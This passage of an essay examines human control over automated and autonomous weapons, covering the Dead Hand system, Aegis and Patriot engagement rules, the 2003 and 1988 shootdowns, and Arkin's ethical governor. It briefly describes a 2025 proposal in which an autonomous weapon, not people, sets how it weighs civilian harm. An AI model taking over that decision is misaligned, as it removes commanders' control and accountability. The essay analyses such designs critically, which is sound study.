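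If approval from any two of the three people is enough, the group wrongly approves 2.8 per cent of the time and wrongly blocks equally often. The missile system has some of this flexibility, because the second vote can come from more than one place. If any two of five crews could launch, and each crew had the same 10 per cent error rates, they would wrongly block a launch only about 0.05 per cent of the time but wrongly approve one 8.1 per cent of the time. Real crews presumably make far fewer errors. Still, each extra crew that can supply the second vote makes the system harder to disable and gives a rogue crew another possible partner.

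All these figures assume that people's errors are independent, and shared false data removes most of the protection. Suppose that in 5 per cent of the cases where people ought to refuse, a faulty sensor shows everyone the same convincing false attack, and they all approve. Each person also makes separate mistakes, so their overall rate of wrong approval is still 10 per cent. All three now wrongly approve about 5 per cent of the time, fifty times as often as when their errors were independent. Adding more people cannot bring the figure below 5 per cent.

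In 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched a nuclear strike. The officer monitoring it, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the system was new and untested. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he discounted the alert and did not report it to his superiors. If he had reported it as genuine, they would have judged the same false signal, probably knowing less about the satellites' faults. The Center speculates that a modern AI decision support system might have shown Petrov dozens of high-confidence alerts at once. If those alerts all came from the same faulty data, they would be no better evidence than a single alert.

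Giving the approvers different evidence would help more, for example by having one rely on satellites and another on ground radar. Launch crews cannot provide this kind of check on a president's decision. If false data has misled the president, the order is still authentic, and both crews are right to confirm that it is.

### Perimeter

If too few crews can vote, the missiles can't be launched. Soviet planners also had to consider a first strike that killed their leaders before they could order retaliation. Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, let those leaders set up the authority to retaliate in advance.

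Outsiders know about it mainly through former insiders and private papers. According to Smith's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Blair revealed the first details in 1993. The journalist David Hoffman later wrote a book, also called *The Dead Hand*, based largely on the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member who kept meticulous technical notebooks. Katayev had a "front row seat" in Soviet arms discussions, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*.

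Perimeter's broad design is fairly well established. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* says the system went on duty in 1985 in a bunker beneath the Ural Mountains. Its sensors monitored for the shaking, light and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If the leadership had been destroyed, the bunker could fire command missiles, which would fly over the country broadcasting launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles. Those missiles could then launch even if their own crews were dead.

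Accounts differ on whether a person had to take the last step. Beudot puts three duty officers in the bunker, waiting to act. In Smith's version, the leaders activated the system when they detected a possible attack, which released part of the secret codes, and a computer then checked for evidence that the attack had happened. *The Soviet Nuclear Defense System*, a hobbyist history that draws on the account of Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet missile forces, treats the Dead Hand as partly a myth. It is also unclear whether Perimeter still works. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarised a *Wired* report that the system remained in operation, but that report is now seventeen years old.

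Perimeter was a case of delegated authority if officers took the last step, but much closer to an autonomous weapon if a computer did. Either way, the leaders had to decide in advance that nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, together with their own silence, would justify retaliation. They could not later say that the explosions were an accident or choose to end the war instead. The officers would have known little more than the sensors showed, but they could at least have doubted the readings, as Petrov did.

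Such a system arguably makes war less likely. Leaders who expect retaliation even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so they can wait to see whether the attack is real. This requires that they trust the system and that it does not mistake some other disaster for a nuclear attack.

### Promises of human control

In 2022 France, Britain and the United States committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons in a joint document submitted to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2024 a summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a non-binding text calling for human control and involvement in actions concerning nuclear weapons. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China did not sign it. Two months later, in Lima, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need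 to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was China's first such statement, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

The United States also has a policy in statute. Section 1638 of its defence act for 2025, reproduced by ETO AGORA, states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* explains that the policy still allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, presents the law as keeping final authorisation under human control. But a person can keep that authority while everyone involved relies on a warning from AI, and they would then all share any error in it.

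The most recent US-Chinese understanding is broader and vaguer. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an interviewer that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His reported remarks did not specifically mention nuclear weapons (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no time frame and announced no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

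Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that governments have readily disavowed the idea of letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

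Perimeter shows how much the Lima statement's principle of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons leaves open. If three officers in the bunker took the last step, the system arguably kept that decision under human control. If a computer took it, defenders could still reply that human leaders had switched the computer on. To exclude either arrangement, negotiators would have to specify who must approve a launch, how late in the process, and with what information. The Lima statement specifies none of these, and it would not require a second person's approval in Washington or Beijing.

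## Automated air defence and engagement rules set in advance

A missile flying at the speed of sound covers 20 kilometres in about a minute. A ship's crew that first detects one at that distance has no time to consult headquarters, so the crew and its superiors must make most of the decision to fire before the missile appears. Air defence units have worked this way for decades, at first with brief standing orders and later also with conditions that a computer can check.

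### Hold, tight and free

The shortest of these orders is the weapons control status. A commander sets it for each unit based on the mission, threat and surroundings, and can give different units different statuses. The American Mind's 2026 essay *Machines Under Command* defines the three statuses. Under weapons hold, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under weapons tight, it may fire only at targets positively identified as hostile. Under weapons free, it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

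A crew may fire on an unidentified aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight. A commander who expects a large raid while friendly pilots are elsewhere might choose weapons free, then change to weapons tight when the pilots head home.

The status leaves "positively identified" to be defined in manuals, code lists and software, which other people write, often long before the commander arrives. The self-defence exception is also broader than it first appears, because a crew that believes a missile is heading towards it may fire under any of the three statuses.

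### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Aegis is the US Navy's system of radars, computers and missiles for defending ships. It entered service in the 1980s, as did Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, describes both in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Each can select and attack targets on its own, supervised by operators who can override it. The automatic modes exist because a large raid could overwhelm the crew. The crew can quickly take back control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

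An Aegis crew sets the computer's behaviour in advance through doctrine statements. Each statement pairs a description of a track (an object the radar is following) with a response. The description can include the track's speed, height, range, heading and identity. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors starts drafting the statements months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. The crew can group statements into packages and switch on a whole package at once during a mass attack. When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew first runs the statements with a hardware switch blocking the weapons, to check whether anything there would make the system fire.

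Scharre describes four modes:

| Mode | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Follows the track | Directs each engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out how to hit the target | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Carries out more of the engagement | Must still act before the ship fires |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that fits the statement | Can only intervene to stop it |

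A ship can use several modes at once. The captain might require a person to act before the ship fires at an aircraft, but allow Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which leave less time to respond.

Suppose a captain approves a statement covering any track that is faster than 350 knots, below 20,000 feet, within 20 nautical miles, heading towards the ship and not identified as friendly. A friendly jet is returning to its carrier at 420 knots and 15,000 feet, on a course that passes over the ship. Its transponder, the radio device that answers an electronic challenge with a code, has failed without the pilot noticing. The jet meets every condition once it comes within 20 miles, and in Auto-Special the computer then fires. In the other three modes a person has to act first. The jet takes two minutes to fly from 20 miles away to 6, and in that time somebody could ask the carrier whether it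 is expecting an aircraft.

The last condition causes the mistake. The computer has no evidence that the jet is hostile, only a missing reply, so this statement amounts to weapons free. Under weapons tight, the drafter would have to require evidence of hostility, such as radar emissions typical of an enemy missile. But if the software labels every fast, approaching, silent track "hostile", the ship can still attack the jet under weapons tight.

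Narrower conditions could let some attacks through. If the height limit were lowered to 200 feet, the statement would spare the jet and still cover missiles that skim the sea, but not those that dive from above. A protected corridor for returning aircraft would help only pilots who stay inside it, and an enemy who discovered the corridor could attack through it.

### Sanders's rules for missile defence

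Aegis crews turn some of their orders into conditions for a computer to apply. In his Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2009), US Navy officer Joshua Sanders proposed doing this for the rules of engagement themselves. He argued that missile defence leaves people too little time to do more than override the computer, so the computer must check and enforce the rules.

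The design centres on a "rules of engagement unit" with two parts. One is an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to incoming data. The other is a structured description of sensors, weapons and commands, and how they relate. The unit produces one of three answers: shoot, don't shoot or wait. Each rule has a condition and an action, so maintainers can change the rules without reprogramming the software that applies them. Sanders expects the president, the defence secretary, regional commanders and lawyers to help write the rules. Few of them can program, so language software would translate rules written in near-ordinary English into code.

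The thesis offers ten sample policies, each beginning with "Shoot if". According to these, the system should shoot if:

- three sources provide data on the target, or two do and an authorised operator accepts the shortage
- the interception would take place inside a preset area
- it would take place a set distance, for example 300 miles, from foreign territory other than the enemy's
- someone has updated the system's database within the past ten days
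- the calculated chance of success is at least 80 per cent
- higher leadership does not override the system.

Sanders calls the policies constraints, which suggests that a target must satisfy all of them, and people reading the list would probably understand it that way. But the sample table of coded rules turns the first policy into a complete instruction to shoot if three sources provide data. If a programmer entered all ten policies in that form, the system would fire when any one of them was true.

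The 80 per cent rule forbids firing at a warhead falling towards a city if the only available shot has a 70 per cent chance of success. A limit like this makes sense for saving interceptors, but somebody has to decide when saving them matters more than trying to stop a warhead. The rule about higher leadership treats silence as consent, although leaders may be silent because their communications have failed.

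Sanders did not build or test the unit. The thesis works through four scenarios, including a launch by an unidentified weapon and an event that turns out to be harmless, and uses diagrams to show what information the parts of the system would exchange. This helps find missing connections but cannot show whether the rules would produce the right answer. The thesis leaves open how to test the system and whether software could find and correct conflicts between the rules.

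### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew's radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They challenged the track electronically, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

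The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado using criteria programmed in advance. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found the rules of engagement too weak to stop a crew from attacking a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

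The Tornado did not reply because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The crew could follow the procedure for flying without a working transponder only if they knew about the failure. The battery could challenge aircraft in an encrypted mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have stopped the Tornado from replying in either mode.

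The battery was also poorly connected to other units. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but those procedures did not take into account where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. The Patriot crew had followed their rules too. US Central Command also concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody had checked whether an aircraft on the return route would fit the description of an enemy missile, which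 a different group had written.

The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which might have saved the aircraft. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In Scharre's account, the battery's computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, perhaps because of interference between Patriot radars. An officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the battery was in its automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and its missiles hit the jet. Neither the automatic mode nor the ready status would have caused the launch without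 the other.

### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Aegis equipment worked properly, and the captain himself decided to fire. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs what happened from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

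The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which served both civilian and military aircraft, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. When the airliner crossed the coast, a crew member labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" under an instruction withheld from the public version of the report. Another operator then picked up a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators think this signal may have come from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment was still set to receive signals from the airfield after the airliner had left. Operators repeated the F-14 identification over the ship's internal voice circuits, and one added it to the airliner's track on the main display.

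After that, several members of the crew reported data that the ship's system did not contain:

| | Ship's recorded data | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing, 13,500 feet when hit | Descending, 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | One code, in a mode that civilian aircraft use | A military code as well |

Medical officers suggested that stress had led one operator to unconsciously distort data to fit the expected attack. The captain's air defence adviser passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without checking the console in front of him. The main display could not show height in real time. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement.

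The Vincennes reported an Iranian F-14 to the task force commander and asked him to approve an attack at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he could not check the ship's mistaken identification, and his approval depended on it. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had judged the aircraft not to be a threat.

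The warnings went unanswered. The investigators thought that the pilot, busy with the climb and two air traffic control centres, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. They also found the warnings ambiguous because it was not clear which aircraft the ship was calling. The captain treated the pilot's silence as one of several signs of hostility, much as the Patriot crew treated the Tornado's missing reply.

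The case partly supports automation. The investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system. CNAS attributes the error to mental overload and suggests that better automated processing of the data might have prevented it. But a badly written rule would have led the ship to fire on the airliner even with correct data. At 20 miles the airliner was flying at 360 knots and about 10,000 feet, heading towards the ship and not identified as friendly, so it met every condition in the example about the returning jet. In Auto-Special, a ship with that statement would have fired at 20 miles, whereas the captain held off until the airliner was about 10 miles away. If the statement had also required the track to be descending, the airliner would not have met its conditions.

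Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, proposed telling Iran of a new rule under which US forces would presume a large aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 had clearance to climb to 14,000 feet, so the rule would not have protected it. Fogarty therefore wanted airliners to climb over land before crossing the water. His superior, General George Crist, rejected the message to Iran because the international civil aviation body was already handling the relevant points.

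### One set of orders for all autonomous weapons

*Machines Under Command* proposes that the US military use weapons control statuses to govern all autonomous weapons. The responsible commander would set the status for each system. The easier it is to tell targets from everything else, the more permissive the status could be. According to The American Mind, a publication of the conservative Claremont Institute, a machine hunting warships in the Taiwan Strait could operate under weapons free or tight if the strait were a declared conflict zone with little civilian shipping. In central Tehran, a machine would operate under weapons hold, with a person authorising each attack.

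US policy, Directive 3000.09, already lets the degree of human control vary with the weapon and the mission. The essay proposes expressing that variation through the statuses that crews and commanders already know. It argues that a status is "a decision with a name and an owner", so the public would know whom to hold responsible. The public already trusts commanders to set these statuses for human crews and, according to the essay, has no reason to trust them less with machines.

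This would be better than leaving engineers and operators to improvise. A commander can change a status quickly when friendly aircraft enter an area, and an investigator can later ask who set it. But the status alone would not have prevented any of the three shootdowns.

Weapons hold would not have prevented the shootdowns of the Tornado and the airliner, because it allows fire in self-defence, and both the Patriot crew and the captain of the Vincennes believed that they were defending themselves. Weapons tight, which allows fire only at targets identified as hostile, would not have prevented them either, because the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a hostile missile and the Vincennes's crew had identified the airliner as an F-14. In the F/A-18 case, the officer gave no order to fire, so the outcome depended on the battery's actual settings. A commander could have announced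 weapons hold while the equipment remained ready to fire automatically.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes brittleness and opacity as design problems that operators cannot fix. Once a military fields a system, the conditions for overseeing it are largely set. The Tornado case supports this, because none of the three statuses (hold, tight or free) would have narrowed the missile criteria. A fuller version of the essay's proposal could require commanders to approve those criteria along with the status, and require engineers to ensure that each status changes the machine's settings. Commanders would then need to know what the software treats as evidence of hostility, including whether a missing reply counts.

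Deciding which places are uncluttered is also harder than the contrast between Taiwan and Tehran suggests. The Vincennes was at sea, but at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the region's airspace in one week that July. The Patriot battery had to watch for Iraqi missiles in airspace full of coalition aircraft. The Taiwan Strait is a busy shipping route in peacetime, and during a war Taiwanese and American warships might be there too. A machine that treated every warship as hostile could sink one of them, so a commander would have to reassess whether the area was uncluttered whenever the traffic changed.

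### Identity on land

Targets are easier to identify in the air than on land. In *Cutting the Cord* (2014), Rob Trsek, a US Air Force pilot, argues for using autonomous weapons in air combat and on preselected ground targets, because machines can distinguish aircraft, tanks and missile launchers better than they can distinguish fighters from civilians. He notes that pilots already rely on electronic identification to fire at aircraft too distant to see. A machine could check the same criteria, and a commander could set the confidence level required before it fires. If those criteria led to a wrongful attack, the person who set them would be responsible.

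Trsek also describes how, in 1994, two US F-15 pilots over northern Iraq misidentified two American Black Hawk helicopters by sight as Soviet-made ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters' transponders had the wrong settings, and the crew of a US radar aircraft knew the helicopters were in the area but did not tell the pilots. A machine might have recognised the helicopters' shape more accurately, but it could have made the same mistake if it had relied on a correct transponder reply or a message from the radar aircraft.

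On land, a missing reply means even less, since civilians carry no military transponders. Under weapons free, a machine in a town could attack everyone it had not identified as friendly, which would include almost the entire population. The principle of distinction forbids that. Weapons tight requires positive identification, but no signal shows when a person starts or stops taking a direct part in the fighting. Vehicles are easier to recognise by type, although opposing armies sometimes use the same models and can capture each other's vehicles.

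According to CNAS, the US military's Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers and destroy any object that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they feared that it would attack the wrong things, especially on longer searches over larger areas. A data link could have let people check its choices, but it would have added expense and created new weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

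The essay proposes weapons hold for cities, under which a person authorises each attack. The machine then acts as an autonomous weapon only when it fires in self-defence. That exception protects the lives of a human crew, but an unmanned machine has nobody on board, so the commander would have to decide whether it may kill people to avoid being destroyed.

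## Machines that check an attack against law and orders

In the late 2000s, with US Army funding, roboticist Ronald Arkin's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype that checks each attack against the law and the mission's orders before a drone may fire. Arkin thinks an unmanned machine should be sacrificed if the alternative is harming civilians. Soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence, but *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) argues that this excuse is never necessary for a robot. Arkin hoped such advantages would let machines follow the law of war more consistently than soldiers do.

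### Arkin's ethical governor

The team named the prototype the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the drone's control software and its weapons. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor allows it, blocks it, or changes the weapon or release point.

The governor works from a list of constraints, each either a prohibition or an obligation. Each entry records the rule's source, whether it is active, its meaning in plain English, and a logical condition. For example, the entry protecting cultural property applies when the software has identified a target and that target is near a cultural landmark. Long-term memory holds prohibitions from the law of war and standing rules of engagement. Short-term memory holds the rules for the current mission, which supply the obligations and can add prohibitions.

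For each proposed attack, the governor goes through four steps:

1. It turns sensor data and intelligence into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is near a hospital". A target counts as identified only if the sensors' certainty passes a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It checks every active prohibition and blocks the attack if even one applies.
3. It checks the obligations and blocks the attack unless at least one applies.
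4. It looks for a weapon and a release position that keep civilian harm acceptably low, and blocks the attack if it finds none.

The second and third steps require every prohibition (F₁, F₂ and so on) to be false and at least one obligation (O₁, O₂ and so on) to be true.

In the third step, whoever translates the rules of engagement must turn "may attack" into "must attack". Rules of engagement mostly permit attacks, which leaves a commander free to hold fire. Arkin and colleagues consider permission too weak a basis for a machine to kill, because an explicit obligation makes it clearer who is responsible. A pilot with permission to bomb convoys can decide that two old trucks are not worth a bomb, but the translated rule allows no such discretion unless someone writes it in.

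In the fourth step, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every position from which the drone could release it. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage from the others, and keeps the least harmful. If that is still too much harm for a target of this importance, it tries the next weapon. A table defines how much is too much:

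| Importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin's team made these values up for the demonstration. In a real system, somebody would have to set them and the boundaries between low, medium and high, and would thereby make most of the proportionality judgment before anyone had seen the target. The row for the most important targets is also hard to reconcile with the law, which forbids excessive harm however important the target is.

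### The cemetery and the convoy

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The targets had an importance of 2, and the control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

In the first scenario, enemy fighters gather at a funeral in a cemetery. Arkin's team based it on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so a prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack.

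In the second, an enemy convoy stopped with a hospital to its west, a block of flats to its north and a taxi to its south. No rule prohibited attacking the convoy itself, and a mission rule that "enemy convoys must be engaged" required it. Some release positions for the bomb would have damaged the hospital. The governor found one that spared both buildings, although the bomb might still kill the people in the taxi.

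The governor followed its rules in both cases, but the simulation supplied the facts, including who was a fighter and where the hospital stood. Arkin's team calls accurate target identification a major assumption of the research. The scenarios therefore show that the logic works on correct information, but they don't measure how often a real drone would have that information.

The convoy example also shows a weakness in the search for a weapon, which stops at the first one that causes an acceptable amount of harm and so never compares the bomb with the missiles. In the team's invented figures, the bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and can hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. Each Hellfire missile has a 20 per cent chance and can hurt civilians up to 20 feet away. If the chances are independent, firing all four missiles would destroy the convoy 59 per cent of the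 time and probably spare the taxi. A commander could reasonably prefer either option, and the duty to take precautions requires somebody to consider both.

When a prohibition conflicts with an obligation, the prohibition wins, as it did in the cemetery. A mission order cannot remove a legal rule from long-term memory, because changing that memory requires two people's permission. The governor handles conflicts between mission orders less well. For example, one headquarters might order the drone to attack all convoys, and a later order might be to attack convoys that carry missiles. If the translator enters the second order as another obligation, the first still authorises an attack on a convoy carrying food to troops. Only a prohibition can narrow an earlier order. Sanders's coded rules for missile defence had a similar fault, since any one of them could trigger a shot.

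### Who authorises and who overrides

A separate module, the responsibility advisor, records who accepted the rules. Before a mission, the operator enters their name, military ID number and the date of their last training course, then picks a mission that a superior has already approved. The screen shows the mission's obligations one at a time, with similar past cases, and the operator has to accept each one. The screen then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

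The operator accepts decisions that many others made. States agreed the treaties, an officer wrote the rules of engagement, somebody translated them into logic, and a commander approved the mission. The operator's signature should not hide the role of the people who wrote the rules and translated them. Arkin and colleagues hold those people responsible too, and point out that badly worded rules have already contributed to soldiers' deaths and to violations of the law.

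Arkin and colleagues tried the advisor on the cemetery scenario and on one based on a video in which an Apache helicopter crew, acting on instructions, killed a wounded man. An experimenter posed as an inexperienced user, and the screen showed the right obligations and prohibitions each time. These trials tested only the display, and they planned further experiments on whether the advice made users obey the law more often. The effect on users matters more, because people who tick the same boxes every day may stop reading them.

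A single operator can stop an attack immediately, but firing against the governor's verdict requires coded approval from two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The operator must first read and acknowledge every prohibition that the attack would break, and the system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that such reports would "hopefully" discourage illegal attacks, and that it was unclear whether the Pentagon would use the design.

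Arkin and colleagues justify this override with the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that leaders may have to break the laws of war to prevent an imminent catastrophe. A more ordinary reason is that the governor may be wrong, for example because an old map shows a hospital that closed years ago. Even so, they suggest it may be wiser to leave the override out, so that the system can only err by holding fire.

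Their override logic combines the governor's verdict and the operator's override with an "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. This can be dangerous if the governor changes its verdict while the override is on. Suppose an operator uses the override to stop an attack because a bus is approaching. A second later the governor detects the bus and withdraws permission. If the override is still on, it reverses that verdict too, and the drone may fire. Engineers can avoid this by building separate controls for stopping and firing, which the two-person check would need anyway.

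### A commander's assessment as linked tests

Arkin's governor checks an attack that other software has proposed. In 2022, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, three researchers in the Netherlands, presented a design that would also choose the attack. Their paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, was presented at COINE, a workshop on norms for systems of software agents. The design represents a commander's whole targeting assessment as linked tests. Machine-learning software predicts what each possible attack would do and scores the results. Explicit rules then check the scores against the law.

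Suppose the target is an enemy rocket depot near some houses. The numbers here are invented, because Kwik and colleagues describe a structure but have not built or tested a system.

The commander first sets a goal as a minimum score for military advantage, say 50 out of 100. The software lists three ways to attack: a large bomb by day, a small bomb at night, or cannon fire to block the loading ramp. It then predicts the possible results of each. The small bomb has an 80 per cent chance of hitting the depot and a 20 per cent chance of landing among the houses.

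The software scores those results with a model trained on many examples that people have labelled with numbers for military advantage, civilian life and other values. The model gives a hit 70 for advantage and 5 for harm, and a miss 0 for advantage and 30 for harm. The small bomb's expected advantage is therefore 0.8 × 70 = 56, and its expected harm is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10.

The software then applies five tests. One removes attacks that would break a weapons treaty, and another removes attacks that would not achieve the commander's goal. The proportionality test divides an attack's harm by its military advantage and rejects the attack if the result exceeds a limit, p, set here at 0.4. The minimisation test keeps the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. The last test chooses among targets that offer a similar advantage by picking the one whose attack endangers civilians least,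 so it does not apply to a single depot. The software ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage.

| Attack | Advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage | Meets goal? | Proportionate? | Lowest ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb by day | 80 | 40 | 0.50 | yes | no | no |
| Small bomb at night | 56 | 10 | 0.18 | yes | yes | no |
| Cannon fire on the ramp | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | no | yes | yes |

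No attack passes every test. The small bomb would achieve the goal and is proportionate, but it fails the minimisation test because the cannon fire, which would not achieve the goal, has a lower ratio of harm to advantage. A commander would rule out the cannon fire first and then choose the less harmful of the other two attacks. Engineers could program the same order, but the published design runs each test on the full list. Its minimisation formula also compares ratios, although the law is concerned with harm. An attack with an advantage of 100 and a harm of 15 would rank above the small bomb, even though it would hurt more people.

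Before the software can assess the depot, people have to supply:

- the commander's minimum scores
- the labels on the training examples
- the proportionality limit, p
- how close two advantages must be to count as similar
- the treaty restrictions, written as rules.

The training labels may matter most. If three annotators score the harm from one result as 10, 20 and 60, a model trained on all three will typically learn something near 30, which none of them chose. This resembles judgment aggregation, but with numbers, and it happens before any commander is involved. Kwik and colleagues accept that the learned part will be hard to explain, but argue that the law requires transparency mainly in the legal tests and treats estimates of harm and advantage as subjective anyway. But an investigator who learns that 0.18 is below 0.4 still does not know why the harm was estimated at 10, a question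 a commander could at least answer.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) suggests that an autonomous weapon, rather than people, should set how much weight to give to protecting its own side's forces and how much to proportionality. The weapon would derive these weights by simulating many situations, then decide whether to fire. No person would have decided how much danger to civilians is acceptable to protect soldiers.

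In the COINE design, an attack must pass every test, so neither an order nor a commander's goal can outweigh the law. Kwik and colleagues encode only legal duties and the commander's goals, and leave each country to add its own policies. If a country adds its standing and mission rules as further tests, the strictest rule always prevails. An order to destroy every fuel depot in a crowded town, combined with a tight limit on civilian harm, would then leave no permitted attacks. That result is safe provided the software reports which test ruled out each attack, so that the people who gave the orders can resolve the conflict.

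### Schieman's three objections

Kevin Schieman, of the US Military Academy, doubts that engineers appreciate how hard it is to follow the law. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) describes three difficulties but does not claim that any of them is impossible to overcome.

The first is that laws contain rules of different kinds. Some name a precise act in a precise situation, as a line of computer code does, while others are as general as "treat people with respect". Some forbid, some require and some permit. Soldiers mostly grasp these differences without thinking about them, but a programmer has to represent them. Arkin's fairly good answer is to encode the rules that matter to a mission rather than the law as a whole. He told Robohub, a robotics website, that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". His argument is convincing for a ban on attacking hospitals.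 The governor does leave out permissions, as the convoy rule showed, but a designer could add a third type of rule for them.

Schieman's second objection is that some legal words change meaning between communities and situations. A treaty requires attackers at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Depending on the standard for "reasonable", this rule can be very strict or restrict hardly anybody. Arkin would have experts decide what such words mean before the mission and show the operator the result. Kwik and colleagues would avoid defining the words by having people label examples from which software learns the pattern. Both approaches work best in situations that resemble ones people have already considered. The second also makes the meaning of the law depend on who labels the examples.

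Finally, Schieman argues that people rarely apply a rule in isolation. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing enemies "treacherously", and lawyers generally read this as a ban on assassination in wartime, which few people would guess from the text. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent. During counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked civilian vehicles, even some that seemed to be carrying the wounded, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Soldiers had to reconcile that permission with the purpose of protecting medical vehicles.

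Arkin's governor would not reconcile them. A prohibition on attacking marked ambulances does not cover an unmarked car, but an obligation to attack vehicles recovering weapons might. The governor would allow the attack unless somebody had foreseen the problem and written another prohibition. The COINE design does somewhat better because all its tests use the same estimates of harm and advantage. Annotators could have given killing the wounded a high harm score, but only if somebody had included such cases among the examples.

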